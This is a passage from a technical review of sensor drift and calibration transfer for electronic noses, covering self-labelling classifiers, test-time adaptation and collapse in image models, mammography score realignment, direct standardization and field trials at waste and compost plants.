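| Neural network | 55% | −9 | −30 | +16 | +19 |
| Partial least squares | 42% | −7 | −16 | +21 | +31 |
| Random forest | 80% | +2 | −36 | +8 | +2 |

The same idea raised one classifier's accuracy from 42 to 73 per cent and cut another's from 80 to 44. The Mahalanobis distance had improved all four classifiers on simulated data, where every gas drifted in the same direction, but it made two of them worse on the real data. Di Carlo and colleagues write that the best choice depends on the dataset, but an operator without new labels can't test which choice is best.

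Some methods update the classifier only when it is confident. Holmberg and colleagues updated theirs only when one gas fitted the readings much better than the others. With three sensors and four alcohols, accuracy over 35 days was 91 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for a fixed model. This rule keeps out doubtful samples, but a badly poisoned sensor can make the classifier confident in wrong answers. Rudnitskaya found no published strategy for cases where drift has already moved new samples into the wrong classes.

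### Results from 2026 and the reliance on one dataset

*Sensor Drift Compensation via Olfactory system and Reservoir Computing*, from August 2026, applies self-labelling to one sample at a time, without storing earlier ones. Its network builds on the olfactory model by Imam and Cleland and imitates neurons that communicate in brief spikes. The network labels each sample according to which output neuron responds most strongly, then strengthens the connections that led to that response.

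The researchers simulated gradual drift, random drift, sensor failure and abrupt changes. They trained the network on the first ten of 50 stages and let it adapt without labels during the other 40. It identified gases more accurately than versions that lacked the spiking front end or did not keep learning. But every stage contained one sample of each of five gases, so the experiments did not test the network on a long run of the same gas.

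The paper reports that the method consistently outperformed component correction, a classifier ensemble and a domain-adaptation method on the San Diego data. This comparison uses only the gas on which each method did best. If the score is the share of that gas's samples identified correctly, a classifier that always output "ethanol" would score 100 per cent. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about accuracy across all six gases.

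*LDAC-Net* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026), also from August, instead trains a network to handle drift and leaves it unchanged afterwards, so the network needs labelled data from the old conditions but no data from the new ones. Its first stage rescales each sensor's recording by subtracting the average and dividing by the spread. The second calculates how much the signal changes over several intervals, because the speed of a response can help to identify a gas.

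Rescaling each sensor separately cancels changes in both its baseline and its sensitivity. It would also cancel the difference between ethanol at (4, 2) and acetone at (2, 4), unless the two gases produced curves of different shapes. LDAC-Net therefore includes a small component that can restore some information about the original level and spread. When Zhang and colleagues removed this component, accuracy on 50 foods, herbs and spices fell from 68.2 to 54.2 per cent. In this dataset, then, much of the information that a strict drift correction would discard was useful for identifying the substance.

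The 50-substance result of 68.2 per cent comes from training on five recording days and testing on the sixth. The best comparison model reached 53.8 per cent. Zhang and colleagues also tried seven other sets of time intervals, which gave 63.6 to 64.9 per cent. They appear to have chosen the best set by its score on the same test days, so that result may be slightly too high.

The harder test for drift used Wörner and colleagues' twelve-month record from 62 sensors. Zhang and colleagues trained the models on the earliest days and tested them on the latest. LDAC-Net identified 70.6 per cent of samples correctly, and the best comparison model 62.6 per cent. LDAC-Net was wrong on almost three samples in ten, even though there were only three substances to choose from. Both datasets were recorded under controlled conditions, and the researchers have not yet tested the network outside them.

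This second record is valuable because most of the field relies on the San Diego data. *A Comprehensive Review of Algorithms for Drift Compensation* warns that good scores on that data may mean researchers have fitted their methods to the peculiarities of one dataset. The dataset's six gases are fairly easy to separate, studies divide the batches differently, and many report a single run without a statistical test. The review adds that a method may "overcompensate", removing differences between gases as well as drift, as in the (3, 3) example.

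Rudnitskaya had reached a similar conclusion in 2018. Apart from component correction and one calibration-transfer method, most techniques had appeared only once, in the paper that proposed them. None had been tested for long in real use. Since then, manufacturers have begun to sell gas sensors with built-in compensation software, so buyers may already depend on such corrections.

### Image models that adjust themselves

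In AI research, test-time adaptation methods let a model adjust itself to unlabelled inputs during use. For example, an image model might have to handle fog, a blurred lens or a new camera before anyone can label the new pictures.

Many of these methods minimise entropy, a measure of how undecided the model is. If the model gives each possible category i a probability yᵢ, the entropy is

H = −Σ yᵢ ln yᵢ

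For two categories, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give an entropy of 0.69, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.33, and complete certainty gives 0. A method called Tent changes a small set of the model's parameters after each batch of images to lower the entropy. These parameters control the scale and offset of signals inside the network.

Lower entropy often goes with higher accuracy at first, because the model's leading guess tends to be right and the update reinforces it. But the update doesn't use the true label, so it reinforces wrong guesses too. If the model gives a blurred image of a cat a probability of 0.6 for "dog", the update raises that probability and makes similar cats more likely to be classified as dogs in the next batch. A model that called every image a dog with complete certainty would have an entropy of zero, which is the same problem as moving every gas onto acetone's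 centre.

Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, tested how long such methods keep working. They built sequences of 7.5 million images in which one kind of distortion gradually changed into another, such as fog into rain. They set the strength of the distortions to keep the task equally difficult throughout, so a fall in accuracy had to come from the adaptation. They define collapse as a fall in accuracy below that of the same model without adaptation.

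The table gives average accuracy for a widely used image network at three levels of difficulty, with 1,000 categories to choose from.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| Recalculating signal averages and spreads for each batch | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| ETA: learning only from confident and varied outputs | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
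| EATA: the same, with a penalty for moving far from the original model | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb: ETA with a reset every 1,000 batches | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

The method in the second row, which is never trained on its own predictions, did not collapse, while Tent collapsed at every level. ETA had looked stable on an older benchmark a tenth as long, where its accuracy was 43.8 per cent, against 18.0 per cent without adaptation. On the longer test, its accuracy could fall close to that of random guessing.

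Periodic resetting restores the original model and lets it adapt again. This works because ETA adapts quickly. It reached its best accuracy after about 12,500 images and then declined more slowly than it had improved, so accuracy is poor only briefly after each reset. The interval made little difference. Accuracy was 46.0 per cent with resets every 500 batches and 46.4 per cent with resets every 2,000.

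Resetting matched or beat the more elaborate methods on every benchmark in the study. When Press and colleagues used a vision transformer, a different design of image model, the strongest competitor, EATA, collapsed. It scored 38.5 per cent at medium difficulty, compared with 42.0 without adaptation and 50.2 with resetting. But at the hardest level, one of the nine networks did slightly worse with resetting than without adaptation, scoring 8.0 per cent compared with 9.3.

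Collapse gives little useful warning. Entropy minimisation raises a model's confidence by design, so high confidence does not show that the model is still accurate. Press and colleagues also found that the model's weights kept growing as it adapted, but they grew dramatically only after accuracy had collapsed, so an engineer monitoring them would notice too late.

*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) finds that the problem persists in newer methods and with other kinds of shift. Some of these methods take their labels from a "teacher", a slowly changing average of the model's recent versions. In theory, this should prevent the decline. The paper criticises resetting because accuracy drops sharply after each reset and no single reset interval is likely to suit every case. Its own method performs about as well as RDumb without tuning, so the simple reset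 is still competitive three years later.

Resetting also suits temporary changes better than permanent ones. Once fog lifts, the original model is a good starting point. A poisoned sensor doesn't recover, so every reset would bring back a boundary that puts ethanol on the acetone side, and the self-labelling would start again from wrong answers.

### Realigning mammography scores after a scanner change

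A more limited correction changes only the model's output. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, studied a model that scores each mammogram for the likelihood of cancer. The clinic flags every image that scores above a fixed threshold. A new scanner can raise or lower all the scores, so the old threshold flags too many images or too few, even if the model still ranks cancers above healthy tissue as well as before.

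The correction replaces each new score with the old score of the same rank. If a score of 0.7 exceeds 90 per cent of scores on the new scanner, and 0.5 exceeded 90 per cent on the old one, 0.7 becomes 0.5. The threshold stays the same. The method needs stored scores from the old scanner and some unlabelled images from the new one. About 250 new cases (1,000 images) were enough to restore the intended balance, and results were stable with 500 cases.

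Roschewitz and colleagues had set the threshold so that recall, here the share of cancers flagged, equalled specificity, the share of healthy cases correctly left unflagged. On three unfamiliar scanners the two figures moved apart, and the correction largely brought them back together. The researchers also report Youden's index, which is recall plus specificity minus 1:

| Scanner | Before correction | After correction |
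|---|---|---|
| B | 0.295 | 0.651 |
| C | 0.599 | 0.594 |
| D | 0.644 | 0.640 |

Only scanner B gained on this combined measure. For the other two, the correction helped by achieving the intended trade-off between missed cancers and false alarms. When a simulated software update sharpened the images, the correction used scores from the previous two weeks and soon restored that trade-off.

The method assumes that roughly the same share of patients have cancer on the old and new scanners. Suppose 2 per cent of women at a screening centre have cancer, and the model's recall and specificity are both 80 per cent. Among 1,000 women, it flags 16 of the 20 with cancer and 196 of the 980 without, 212 in all. A clinic for women with symptoms then installs the same scanner, and 20 per cent of its patients have cancer. Without the correction, the model would flag 320 of 1,000 women there, 160 with cancer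 and 160 without. Nothing is wrong with the scanner, but the correction still forces the scores back to the screening centre's distribution, so the model flags only 212 women. Some of the 108 who lose their flag are likely to have cancer.

Roschewitz and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable for screening programmes, where cancer rates are usually known and similar between sites. If a clinic knows that its rate differs, it can adjust the stored set of scores to match. If the clinic doesn't know why the scores have changed, the researchers advise against automatic correction. They suggest waiting a few days between detecting a shift and correcting it, so that staff can look for other causes.

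The correction also cannot improve the ranking, because it keeps the scores in the same order. If a new scanner makes some cancers score lower than normal tissue, realignment cannot bring them back above the threshold without also flagging healthy women. *Causality matters in medical imaging* describes two further changes that a clinic cannot correct without strong assumptions. In one, the disease looks different in the new patients. In the other, doctors label the same image differently, and the clinic may have to relabel some of its images. Roschewitz and colleagues therefore recommend that clinics keep validating the model on local cases and audit it regularly.

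## Transfer experiments: carrying a trained model to another instrument

Calibration transfer makes a model built on one instrument work on another by using a few samples measured on both. It can also help correct for drift in a single instrument, provided the operator measured the samples when the instrument was new and can measure them again. Most of the corrections in the previous section were designed to avoid new reference samples. Calibration transfer requires some, but is designed to keep the number small.

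### A problem from near-infrared spectroscopy

The method comes from chemometrics, the statistics of chemical measurement. A near-infrared spectrometer shines light on a sample, such as wheat, and records how much it absorbs at hundreds of wavelengths. Water, protein and starch absorb in overlapping bands, so chemists train a model on the whole spectrum to estimate the protein content. A good model may need hundreds of training samples, each of which a laboratory must first analyse by a slower method. A second spectrometer of the same design has a slightly different lamp, detector and wavelength scale, so the model is less accurate on it. Rudnitskaya notes that chemists have put far more work into transfer for spectrometers than for sensor arrays because industry uses spectrometers widely. Operators have since kept networks of grain analysers consistent with one another for years.

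Full calibration of gas sensors is also slow. Saarland University's *Lab Calibrations of MOS Gas Sensors* describes one that exposed the sensors to 200 gas mixtures for 20 minutes each, which took about 67 hours plus flushing time between mixtures. The researchers repeated the calibration after the sensors had spent more than a year in an office.

Even new instruments of the same design can differ greatly. Laref, Losson and colleagues (2018), in *Support Vector Machine Regression for Calibration Transfer between Electronic Noses*, compared two noses built to measure nitrogen dioxide near roads. Both had the same history of use, yet the baselines of one pair of matching sensors differed by the equivalent of 75 parts per billion (ppb), almost a third of the highest concentration in the test. In another pair, 25 ppb of the gas produced 33 millivolts on one sensor and 51 on the other. According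 to *Autonomous Hazardous Gas Detection Systems* (2025), such differences still make it hard to use one calibration for a large network of cheap sensors.

### Correcting the answer

The simplest method, slope-and-bias correction, leaves the readings alone and adjusts the model's numerical output:

corrected value = intercept + slope × predicted value

The operator measures a few known samples on the new instrument and chooses the intercept and slope that best restore their known values. If every sensor has lost half its sensitivity, and readings are proportional to concentration, a slope of 2 is enough.

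Correcting the model's output with a straight line fails when the sensors change unequally. In the two-sensor nose, one unit of ethanol produces readings of (4, 2) on sensors A and B, and one unit of acetone produces (2, 4), so the amount of ethanol in any mixture is (2A − B)/6. When sensor A falls to one-fifth of its sensitivity, ethanol produces (0.8, 2) and the formula gives −0.07 units. Acetone produces (0.4, 4) and the formula gives −0.53. If the operator fits the correction with clean air, which still gives 0, and one unit of ethanol, the slope is −15, and one unit of pure acetone then appears to contain eight units of ethanol. Adding acetone to the known samples does not help, because no straight line can turn both 0 and −0.53 into 0 while turning −0.07 into 1.

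Rudnitskaya reviews two studies that compared slope-and-bias correction with other methods on electronic tongues, which are sensor arrays for liquids. Slope-and-bias correction was the least effective method in both studies.

### Correcting the readings

Direct standardization converts the new instrument's readings into those the old instrument would have given, so the old model can stay as it is. The operator measures the same samples on both instruments and looks for a table of numbers F such that

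X_old ≈ X_new · F

Each row of X_old and X_new contains one sample's readings. A standard calculation, the pseudo-inverse, gives the F that fits best:

F = X_new⁺ · X_old

In the example, the rows of X_new are (0.8, 2) and (0.4, 4), and those of X_old are (4, 2) and (2, 4). The result is F = diag(5, 1), a table with 5 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. It multiplies A's reading by five and leaves B's unchanged, which exactly reproduces the old readings for both gases.

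F also multiplies A's noise by five. If the electronics make A's reading vary by 0.1, the corrected reading varies by 0.5, which is still small compared with the gap of 2 between the two readings for either gas. But if A had kept only a hundredth of its sensitivity, F would multiply the noise by 100, and the corrected reading would vary by 10.

If A no longer responds at all, no F can correct for the loss. Two units of ethanol and one unit of acetone both read (0, 4), so no calculation on the readings can distinguish them. The table shows what direct standardization does in this case, and what happens if the operator has only ethanol to measure.

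| Sensor A | Samples measured on both | Ethanol after correction | Acetone after correction | Classifier's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-fifth of its sensitivity | Ethanol and acetone | (4, 2) | (2, 4) | Both correct |
| One-fifth of its sensitivity | Ethanol | (4, 2) | (7.2, 3.6) | Ethanol for both |
| No response | Ethanol and acetone | (1.6, 2) | (3.2, 4) | Acetone for both |
| No response | Ethanol | (4, 2) | (8, 4) | Ethanol for both |

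In the third row, the operator can see that something is wrong because the corrected readings do not match the old ones. With ethanol alone, they match perfectly, even when A is dead. An operator who tests the correction only on the samples used to fit it would miss the error, so it is worth keeping back a known sample of each gas.

F multiplies readings without adding an offset, so it cannot properly remove a baseline shift. Researchers therefore usually subtract the clean-air reading, or divide by it, before applying F.

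### Fewer numbers to estimate, or a retrained model

For two sensors, F contains four numbers. For a spectrum of 700 wavelengths, it contains 490,000, far more than a few samples can determine. Piecewise direct standardization assumes that each wavelength on the old instrument depends only on a small window of neighbouring wavelengths on the new one. A window of five leaves about 3,500 numbers to estimate. This assumption suits spectrometers, where a slight error in the wavelength scale moves a peak to a neighbouring position.

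The sensors in an array have no such natural neighbours, as Rudnitskaya points out. A window of one, which relates each sensor only to its own counterpart, can still be useful. In the example, the ethanol sample alone then gives factors of 4/0.8 = 5 for A and 2/2 = 1 for B, which also correct the acetone responses. One sample is enough only if A has lost the same share of its response to every gas. That was not true of the siloxane-poisoned sensor described earlier. If an operator had used hydrogen to correct its reaction rates after the first dose, the value for acetone would still have been a third too low.

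Another option is model updating, in which the operator adds a few labelled samples from the new instrument to the old training data and retrains. The operator doesn't have to measure these samples on the old instrument. But five new samples among 200 old ones hardly affect the result, so some versions give the new ones more weight. With a weight of 40 each, the five new samples would count as much as all the old ones together.

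### From controlled gases to human breath

*Calibration transfer and drift counteraction in chemical sensor arrays using Direct Standardization* (Fonollosa Magrinyà, Fernández Romero and colleagues, 2016) reports a widely used test of transfer between sensor arrays. The researchers built five identical units, each with eight metal-oxide sensors, and exposed them to ethanol, ethylene, carbon monoxide and methane. They concluded that a model from one unit can work on the others with fewer samples.

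According to Rudnitskaya, the original model used 20 calibration samples and the transfer used eight, two concentrations of each gas, though her summary table lists five. Direct and piecewise standardization gave lower errors than the study's two other methods, one of which was orthogonal signal correction.

The researchers also corrected readings from one unit with its own readings from other days. Fonollosa's dataset page, *Twin gas sensor arrays* (2016), lists the test days. The longest gap for any unit is 17 days, which is too short to show whether the method can correct for a year of ageing. Because the researchers tested only one unit a day, differences between units also include differences between days. *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Ready for E-Nose Data?* (2026) mentions both sources of variation but still recommends the data for testing models across devices.

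Laref and colleagues avoided the second problem by putting both noses in the same chamber at the same time. They took 508 measurements at ten concentrations of nitrogen dioxide, from 25 to 250 ppb. A program chose the transfer samples, starting with the two most different and then repeatedly adding the one furthest from all those already chosen. Their version compared samples by both concentration and sensor readings. Using concentration alone, it would have started with 25 and 250 ppb, then added 125 or 150.

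They also replaced the table F with support-vector regression, a method that can fit curved relationships. Laref and colleagues compared how many samples each approach needed for acceptable accuracy:

| Approach | Samples from the new nose |
|---|---|
| Support-vector transfer | 10 |
| Direct standardization | At least 30 |
| A new model without transfer | At least 60 |

With ten samples, the typical error (the root mean square) was 8.7 ppb. The paper gives no figure for the error before transfer, but the baseline difference of 75 ppb suggests it was large. An error of 8.7 ppb is small at 250 ppb but about a third of the true value at 25 ppb. The test was also easy because it used a single gas in pure air at only ten concentrations, so ten samples could in principle cover every level.

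Models trained on breath are harder to transfer because breath varies from person to person. In *Modular Breath Analyzer (MBA)*, Jaeschke, Padilla and colleagues (2021) asked 15 volunteers to breathe into three analysers, one after another, before and four hours after eating a hamburger. A classifier trained on one device to distinguish the two conditions reached an AUC of 0.89 on that device, but 0.73 and 0.76 on the other two. Recall fell from 84 to 50 per cent on one of these two devices, and specificity fell from 76 to 55 per cent on the other.

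Jaeschke and colleagues tested transfers with 10, 20, 30 and 40 samples. Piecewise standardization could work well, but only with many more samples than laboratory studies had needed. With that many, it is doubtful whether transfer saves effort, since the original classifier was trained on only 48 samples. For one of the two devices, adding the new samples to the training data and retraining worked better.

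The paired samples also had to come from the same people on both devices. In one test, the researchers instead matched each breath from the first device with a similar breath of the same class from the second, as a hospital might do if its patients had never used both. Direct standardization then did worse than no correction on one device. It also did badly when all the paired samples came from volunteers who had not eaten. The researchers included this test because a hospital would prefer to pair only healthy volunteers, who are easier to recruit than patients. Correcting each sensor using only its counterpart on the other device was safer and mostly kept results above the uncorrected level, but the gain was small.

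Two other methods used unlabelled breaths from the new device. One, correlation alignment, makes the spread of readings and the correlations between sensors match across devices. It improved both results, but it worked best with its main setting high for one device and low for the other. An operator would need some labelled samples to choose the right setting.

### Artificial urine and very small training sets

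Patients need not visit every instrument if chemists can make an artificial sample that behaves like the real one. *Development of a Calibration Transfer Methodology and Experimental Setup for Urine Headspace* (2025) describes an attempt in Milan with synthetic urine. The researchers trained a model to distinguish human urine from urine with added acetone or 4-heptanone, two compounds whose levels earlier work had linked to prostate cancer. They then tried several recipes for synthetic urine and kept three whose sensor readings resembled those of real urine.

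The researchers arranged sensors from three chambers into four nominally identical arrays and transferred the model by direct standardization. On the array it was trained on, the model identified 79 per cent of test samples correctly. Guessing among the three classes would give about 33 per cent.

| From array | To array | Accuracy before | Best accuracy after | Synthetic samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
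| 1 | 2 | 37% | 80% | 15 |
| 1 | 3 | 41% | 78% | 19 |
| 1 | 4 | 55% | 75% | 12 |
| 1 and 2 combined | 3 and 4 combined | 55% | 77% | 8 |

The choice of samples mattered as much as their number. Randomly chosen samples gave more than 70 per cent accuracy in only one of 16 tests. Methods that spread the samples widely, or combined two extremes with typical cases, did much better. Using all three recipes worked better than using one.

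A new clinic would probably get lower accuracies than these. The researchers chose the number of synthetic samples that gave the highest accuracy on the same urine data they report, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the best result runs from 61 to 93 per cent. All the arrays were also in one oven and drew vapour from the same bags. Still, a correction based only on synthetic samples improved the model's accuracy on human urine, so the paired samples need not be human urine.

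Another way to reduce the number of labelled samples needed is to train a fast-learning model from scratch on each instrument. In *Online gas classification at the edge*, Juny Pina, Greatorex and Chicca (2026) built a small network inspired by the insect brain and trained it to identify carbon monoxide, methane and ethylene. Its accuracy was 60 per cent after three labelled exposures, one for each gas, 80 per cent after 21, and 87 per cent after 48. Each exposure lasted 20 seconds, so 48 take 16 minutes. At the fastest learning rate, accuracy fell when the training set became large, because the patterns the network had stored for different gases began to overlap.

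Juny Pina and colleagues suggest that such a network could restore a drifted instrument with little downtime. Their experiments measure how quickly it learns three gases, but do not test it on an array before and after drift. Retraining has a clear advantage over direct standardization because it needs no readings from the old instrument. According to *Sensor Drift Compensation via Olfactory system and Reservoir Computing*, operators often recalibrate with labelled samples because this restores performance reliably.

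Solórzano, Rodríguez-Pérez and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-unit calibration rejects inherent device variability of chemical sensor arrays*, avoided the need for transfer samples by training one model on several copies of an array. The model worked on further copies without a significant loss of accuracy. The manufacturer has to do the extra calibration only once. But a model can learn to ignore only the kinds of difference found among the training copies. If those copies are all new, the training data contain no examples of sensor poisoning.

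### How many samples are enough

The transfers in these studies required from five to more than a hundred samples. Rudnitskaya lists three earlier transfers between noses that used 27, 72 and 138 samples, the last between arrays with different types of sensor. She also describes one that used only five samples of formaldehyde and still reduced the errors for benzene and toluene. Samples of one gas can therefore replace samples of others if the sensors' responses to all of them change in a similar way.

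Direct standardization needs samples that cover every independent way the readings can vary. If the two-sensor nose measured only ethanol, one ethanol sample would be enough, but to distinguish ethanol from acetone it needs a sample of each. Ten more ethanol samples at different strengths would make the estimate for ethanol more precise but add no information about acetone. In breath, thousands of compounds vary between people, which may be why Jaeschke and colleagues needed more pairs than studies of pure gases did.

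### Paired samples for image models

For an image model, a paired sample would be the same object imaged on both the old and the new scanner. A pathology laboratory can make such pairs easily by scanning the same glass slide of tissue on both machines. In mammography, making a pair would expose a woman to a second dose of radiation with no benefit to her. But with such pairs, a clinic would be comparing the same women, so it would not need to assume that cancer is about equally common among the women imaged on each scanner, which the mammography correction described earlier depends on.

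In radiology, a manufactured test object called a phantom could take the place of the synthetic urine. It would have to reproduce the features the model uses to recognise cancer. A plain block of plastic might be enough to compare the brightness of two scanners, but it would have the same weakness as the ethanol-only transfer. Paired data is easiest to get for language models, because researchers who want to map one model's internal activity to another's can give both models the same text.

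Developers could not apply direct standardization to raw pixels, since F for a 224-by-224-pixel colour image would contain about 22.7 billion numbers. They would need a much more restricted correction, such as a single brightness curve for the whole image. Even a perfect correction could not restore detail that the new scanner fails to record. If the scanner blurs out the specks of calcium that reveal some early cancers, images with and without them may look the same, just as two units of ethanol look the same as one unit of acetone when sensor A is dead.

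## Field trials: electronic noses and air sensors outside the laboratory

Outdoors, the gas from a single source changes over time. Romain and Nicolas, in *Monitoring malodours in the environment with an electronic nose*, analysed air from one spot in a composting plant on two different days. Each sample contained about 200 compounds, and the two chemical profiles differed. An electronic nose has to classify both samples as compost, in any weather, even as its sensors age or break.

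### A sensor fault at a waste plant

*Data processing approaches for sensors humidity and drift compensation* (Ratti and Capelli, 2026) describes a 16-month trial at a plant that turns organic municipal waste into biomethane and compost. The researchers installed an odour monitor at the plant's fence, where odours most often blow towards the neighbours. The monitor contained four metal-oxide sensors, two electrochemical sensors for ammonia and hydrogen sulphide, and a detector for volatile organic compounds.

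The researchers collected air from the plant's odour sources on six occasions. A panel measured the strength of the samples by sniffing them at different dilutions. A sample has a strength of 100 odour units if people can only just smell it after a hundredfold dilution. The researchers then diluted the samples with air from the fence, to levels the monitor would normally encounter, and exposed the monitor to them.

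The researchers used samples from March to September 2024 for training and samples from March and July 2025 for testing. The test samples included 11 of clean air, 23 of biogas and 49 of organic-waste odours. The organic-waste category combined air from the waste sheds with exhaust from the biofilter, which is supposed to remove odours. These were originally separate categories, but the researchers merged them because the biofilter was working so badly that its exhaust smelled much like the shed air.

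Some time after training, the baseline of one sensor jumped. The table shows how well the uncorrected model and four corrected models performed after the jump. The last column measures the spread of the monitor's odour strength estimates around the panel's, and the European standard for odour panels sets a limit of 3.

| Model | Accuracy | Recall, clean air | Recall, biogas | Recall, organic waste | Spread |
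|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 44% | 100% | 89% | 4% | Not calculated |
| Orthogonal signal correction, exponential curve | 93% | 100% | 91% | 91% | 3.47 |
| Orthogonal signal correction, power-law curve | 89% | 100% | 82% | 89% | 3.68 |
| Recent baseline, exponential curve | 91% | 100% | 91% | 89% | 3.43 |
| Recent baseline, power-law curve | 88% | 100% | 97% | 80% | 3.95 |

The uncorrected model still recognised clean air every time, so testing it in clean air would have revealed no problem. Its overall accuracy in daily use could also have looked good, because a monitor at a fence may measure clean air most of the time. If 90 of every 100 readings were clean air, 8 were organic waste and 2 were biogas, a model with this recall would classify about 92 correctly but miss nearly all the organic waste.

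The fault was also visible in the sensor's raw resistance, which jumped, and in the uncorrected model's estimates of odour strength, which were almost the same for every sample. But a steady estimate looks normal to an operator who doesn't know that the odours differ. The researchers could measure the loss of accuracy and identify which odours it affected because they knew where each sample came from and the panel had measured its strength independently. Bax, Sironi and Capelli (2020), in *Definition and Application of a Protocol for Electronic Nose Field Performance Testing*, proposed testing electronic noses this way during use, with samples kept separate from the training data.

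### Choosing a correction before the test

All four corrected models compare each metal-oxide sensor's resistance with the resistance expected in odourless air at the current humidity. Ratti and Capelli calculated this reference from an exponential or power-law curve. To deal with drift, they either fitted the curve to only the most recent data, or studied the reference over several months and removed unwanted variation by orthogonal signal correction.

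In an invented example, a sensor reads 100 kilohms in clean air and 60 in an odour. After a fault, it reads 300 and 180. Without correction, the model receives a reading of 180, which is far from anything in its training data. Dividing the odour reading by a recent clean-air reading gives 60 per cent both before and after the fault. This correction works only if the fault changes both readings in the same proportion. It also requires recent clean air, which may be scarce beside a waste plant when an odour lingers for days.

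Ratti and Capelli do not say whether they chose these corrections before they saw the 2025 results. Since all four worked, choosing the best one afterwards would add only a few percentage points. It is less certain that an operator would have been using any of them. *Real-Time Monitoring of Odour Emissions at the Fenceline* (Ratti, Bax and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier trial with the same model of monitor. That trial used a humidity-dependent reference, because changes in the weather moved the signals as much as odours did, but it did not include the new steps against drift. The 2026 trial includes no model with the humidity correction alone, so it can't show how an instrument set up in the earlier way would have performed after the jump.

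The corrected models also gave only rough estimates of odour strength. Their average bias was acceptable, but all four exceeded the limit on spread. At a spread of 3.47, ignoring bias, the monitor could plausibly read anywhere from about 30 to 350 odour units when the panel measures 100. The panel's own results are uncertain by about 50 per cent, and Ratti and Capelli consider the monitor's performance comparable.

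In a landfill trial, Bax, Prudenza and colleagues (2021), in *Drift Compensation on Electronic Nose Data*, fitted a form of orthogonal signal correction to samples from 2017 and 2018 and used the same samples to decide how much variation to remove. They then tested the correction on samples from 2019. Accuracy was 75 per cent, compared with 55 per cent for an uncorrected classifier trained only on 2017 samples, though part of the gain may come from the additional 2018 data. The corrected model had scored 91 per cent in cross-validation on the 2017 and 2018 samples, so cross-validation overestimated its accuracy in 2019.

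The uncorrected classifier swapped two of the landfill's four odours. It labelled every 2019 sample of leachate, the liquid that drains from a landfill, as fresh waste, and every sample of fresh waste as leachate. Both smells are normal at a landfill, so neither label would have looked suspicious. Correcting too much, by removing three or four components of the variation, made the same two odours indistinguishable. The instrument already calibrated itself with butanol, but Bax and colleagues report that this removed drift only for odours chemically similar to butanol.

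### Years of use and replacement sensors

A Belgian group in Arlon, now part of the University of Liège, has some of the longest records from real odour sources. In *Applying the electronic nose in the environment*, Nicolas, Romain and Andre describe a model trained in 1998 to distinguish four sources with 12 tin-oxide sensors. It correctly classified 81.8 per cent of observations in 1999 but only 20 per cent in 2001, below the 25 per cent or so expected from guessing. A later review, *Electronic Noses and Their Applications for Sensory and Analytical Measurements*, describes a fall from 98 to 20 per cent, but the 98 per cent is the model's score on its own training data, so 81.8 per cent is the fairer starting point. The record has only 97 observations, and the sources themselves may have changed over the three years.

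The group's results with component correction, which removes the direction of drift from the data, got worse as it collected more data. In *Three years experiment with the same tin oxide sensor arrays*, Romain, Nicolas and Andre (2002) thought the method should work for real odours if the operator took care. Romain and Nicolas later tested it on 63 measurements of a compost plant and a printing house over 22 months. They scored each method by the variance between the two odours divided by the variance within each, so a higher score means better separation. The score was 33 without correction and 18 with component correction. It rose to 56 when they instead multiplied each sensor's readings by its own factor, estimated from repeated measurements of ethanol. Romain and Nicolas explain that in real measurements it is very difficult to find a single direction of change that comes only from sensor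 drift.

Replacing the sensors caused a failure similar to the one at the waste plant. After Romain and Nicolas fitted new sensors with the same part numbers, the old model recognised clean air every time but ethanol only 40 per cent of the time and compost 33 per cent. Correcting each sensor with its own factor raised all three to 100 per cent. The compost result is more informative than the ethanol result because the group used ethanol to estimate such factors. Clean air, ethanol and compost are also easier to tell apart than two kinds of waste.

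A new set of factors eventually becomes outdated. Romain and Nicolas's *Long term stability of metal oxide-based gas sensors for e-nose environmental applications* describes two arrays of the same six sensor types that ran continuously in one chamber for more than three years. Sensors of the same type changed differently, even though they were exposed to the same air.

The Belgian work also gives a reason not to correct the baseline automatically. In their outdoor tests, Nicolas and colleagues always got the best classification from raw resistance, without subtracting a clean-air reading. Their clean air was coarsely filtered outdoor air, and its impurities added noise. At the Italian waste plant, however, the raw readings gave by far the worst result. Subtracting a noisy reference can therefore reduce accuracy while the sensors are stable but still help when one of them jumps.

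### How long recognition lasts

Kiselev, Sysoev and colleagues (2018), in *On the Temporal Stability of Analyte Recognition with an E-Nose*, tested electronic noses with 38 sensors on a single chip, with ordinary room air as the background. In one experiment, they trained a model on apples and honey within 15 minutes. Readings taken about 15 minutes later matched the training data well, but readings taken after another 40-minute pause were very different. Sensors do not age that fast, and Kiselev and colleagues attribute the change to the room air. On another occasion, opening a window raised one sensor's resistance from 0.8 to about 1.25 megohms.

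Over several weeks, researchers tested whether an electronic nose could distinguish fresh meat from meat that had spent 24 hours at room temperature. They took the first series of measurements in stable summer weather and the second in autumn, after a six-week break. The model needed a few days of labelled autumn samples before it recognised all the later ones. It also learned to distinguish honey from two regions of Kyrgyzstan, but it scored only about 50 per cent, no better than guessing, on honey harvested at different times in one region.

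Kiselev and colleagues' longest test began in April 2009 and ran for more than eight years. The nose had to distinguish a felt pen from cigarette lighter gas. After each exposure, the software added the readings to its training data under the label it had just given them, and kept only the latest six exposures for each substance. The researchers recorded no case in which the nose confused the two. However, they did not count exposures that the software classed as "other" or "error", and they concede that some of these may have been the pen or the lighter. The two substances also produce very different sensor readings, which protects a self-labelling system from reinforcing its own mistakes.

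To check whether the updates were necessary, the researchers trained a model on 35 exposures from April to September 2009 and tested it on three exposures to a lighter the following March. It identified 48 per cent of the readings correctly. Adding any one of the three exposures to the training data raised the score to between 80 and 100 per cent. A new lighter that gave off more gas may have caused the low score, so the result isn't clear evidence of sensor drift.

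In a further analysis, they kept all the old exposures in the training data instead of discarding them. Once the data extended to spring 2010, and so included a winter, the model recognised every later exposure up to September 2013 without further training, even though the sensors' resistance was still drifting. Nicolas and colleagues had found something similar with humidity. A network trained only on dry samples failed on humid ones, but one trained on both succeeded.

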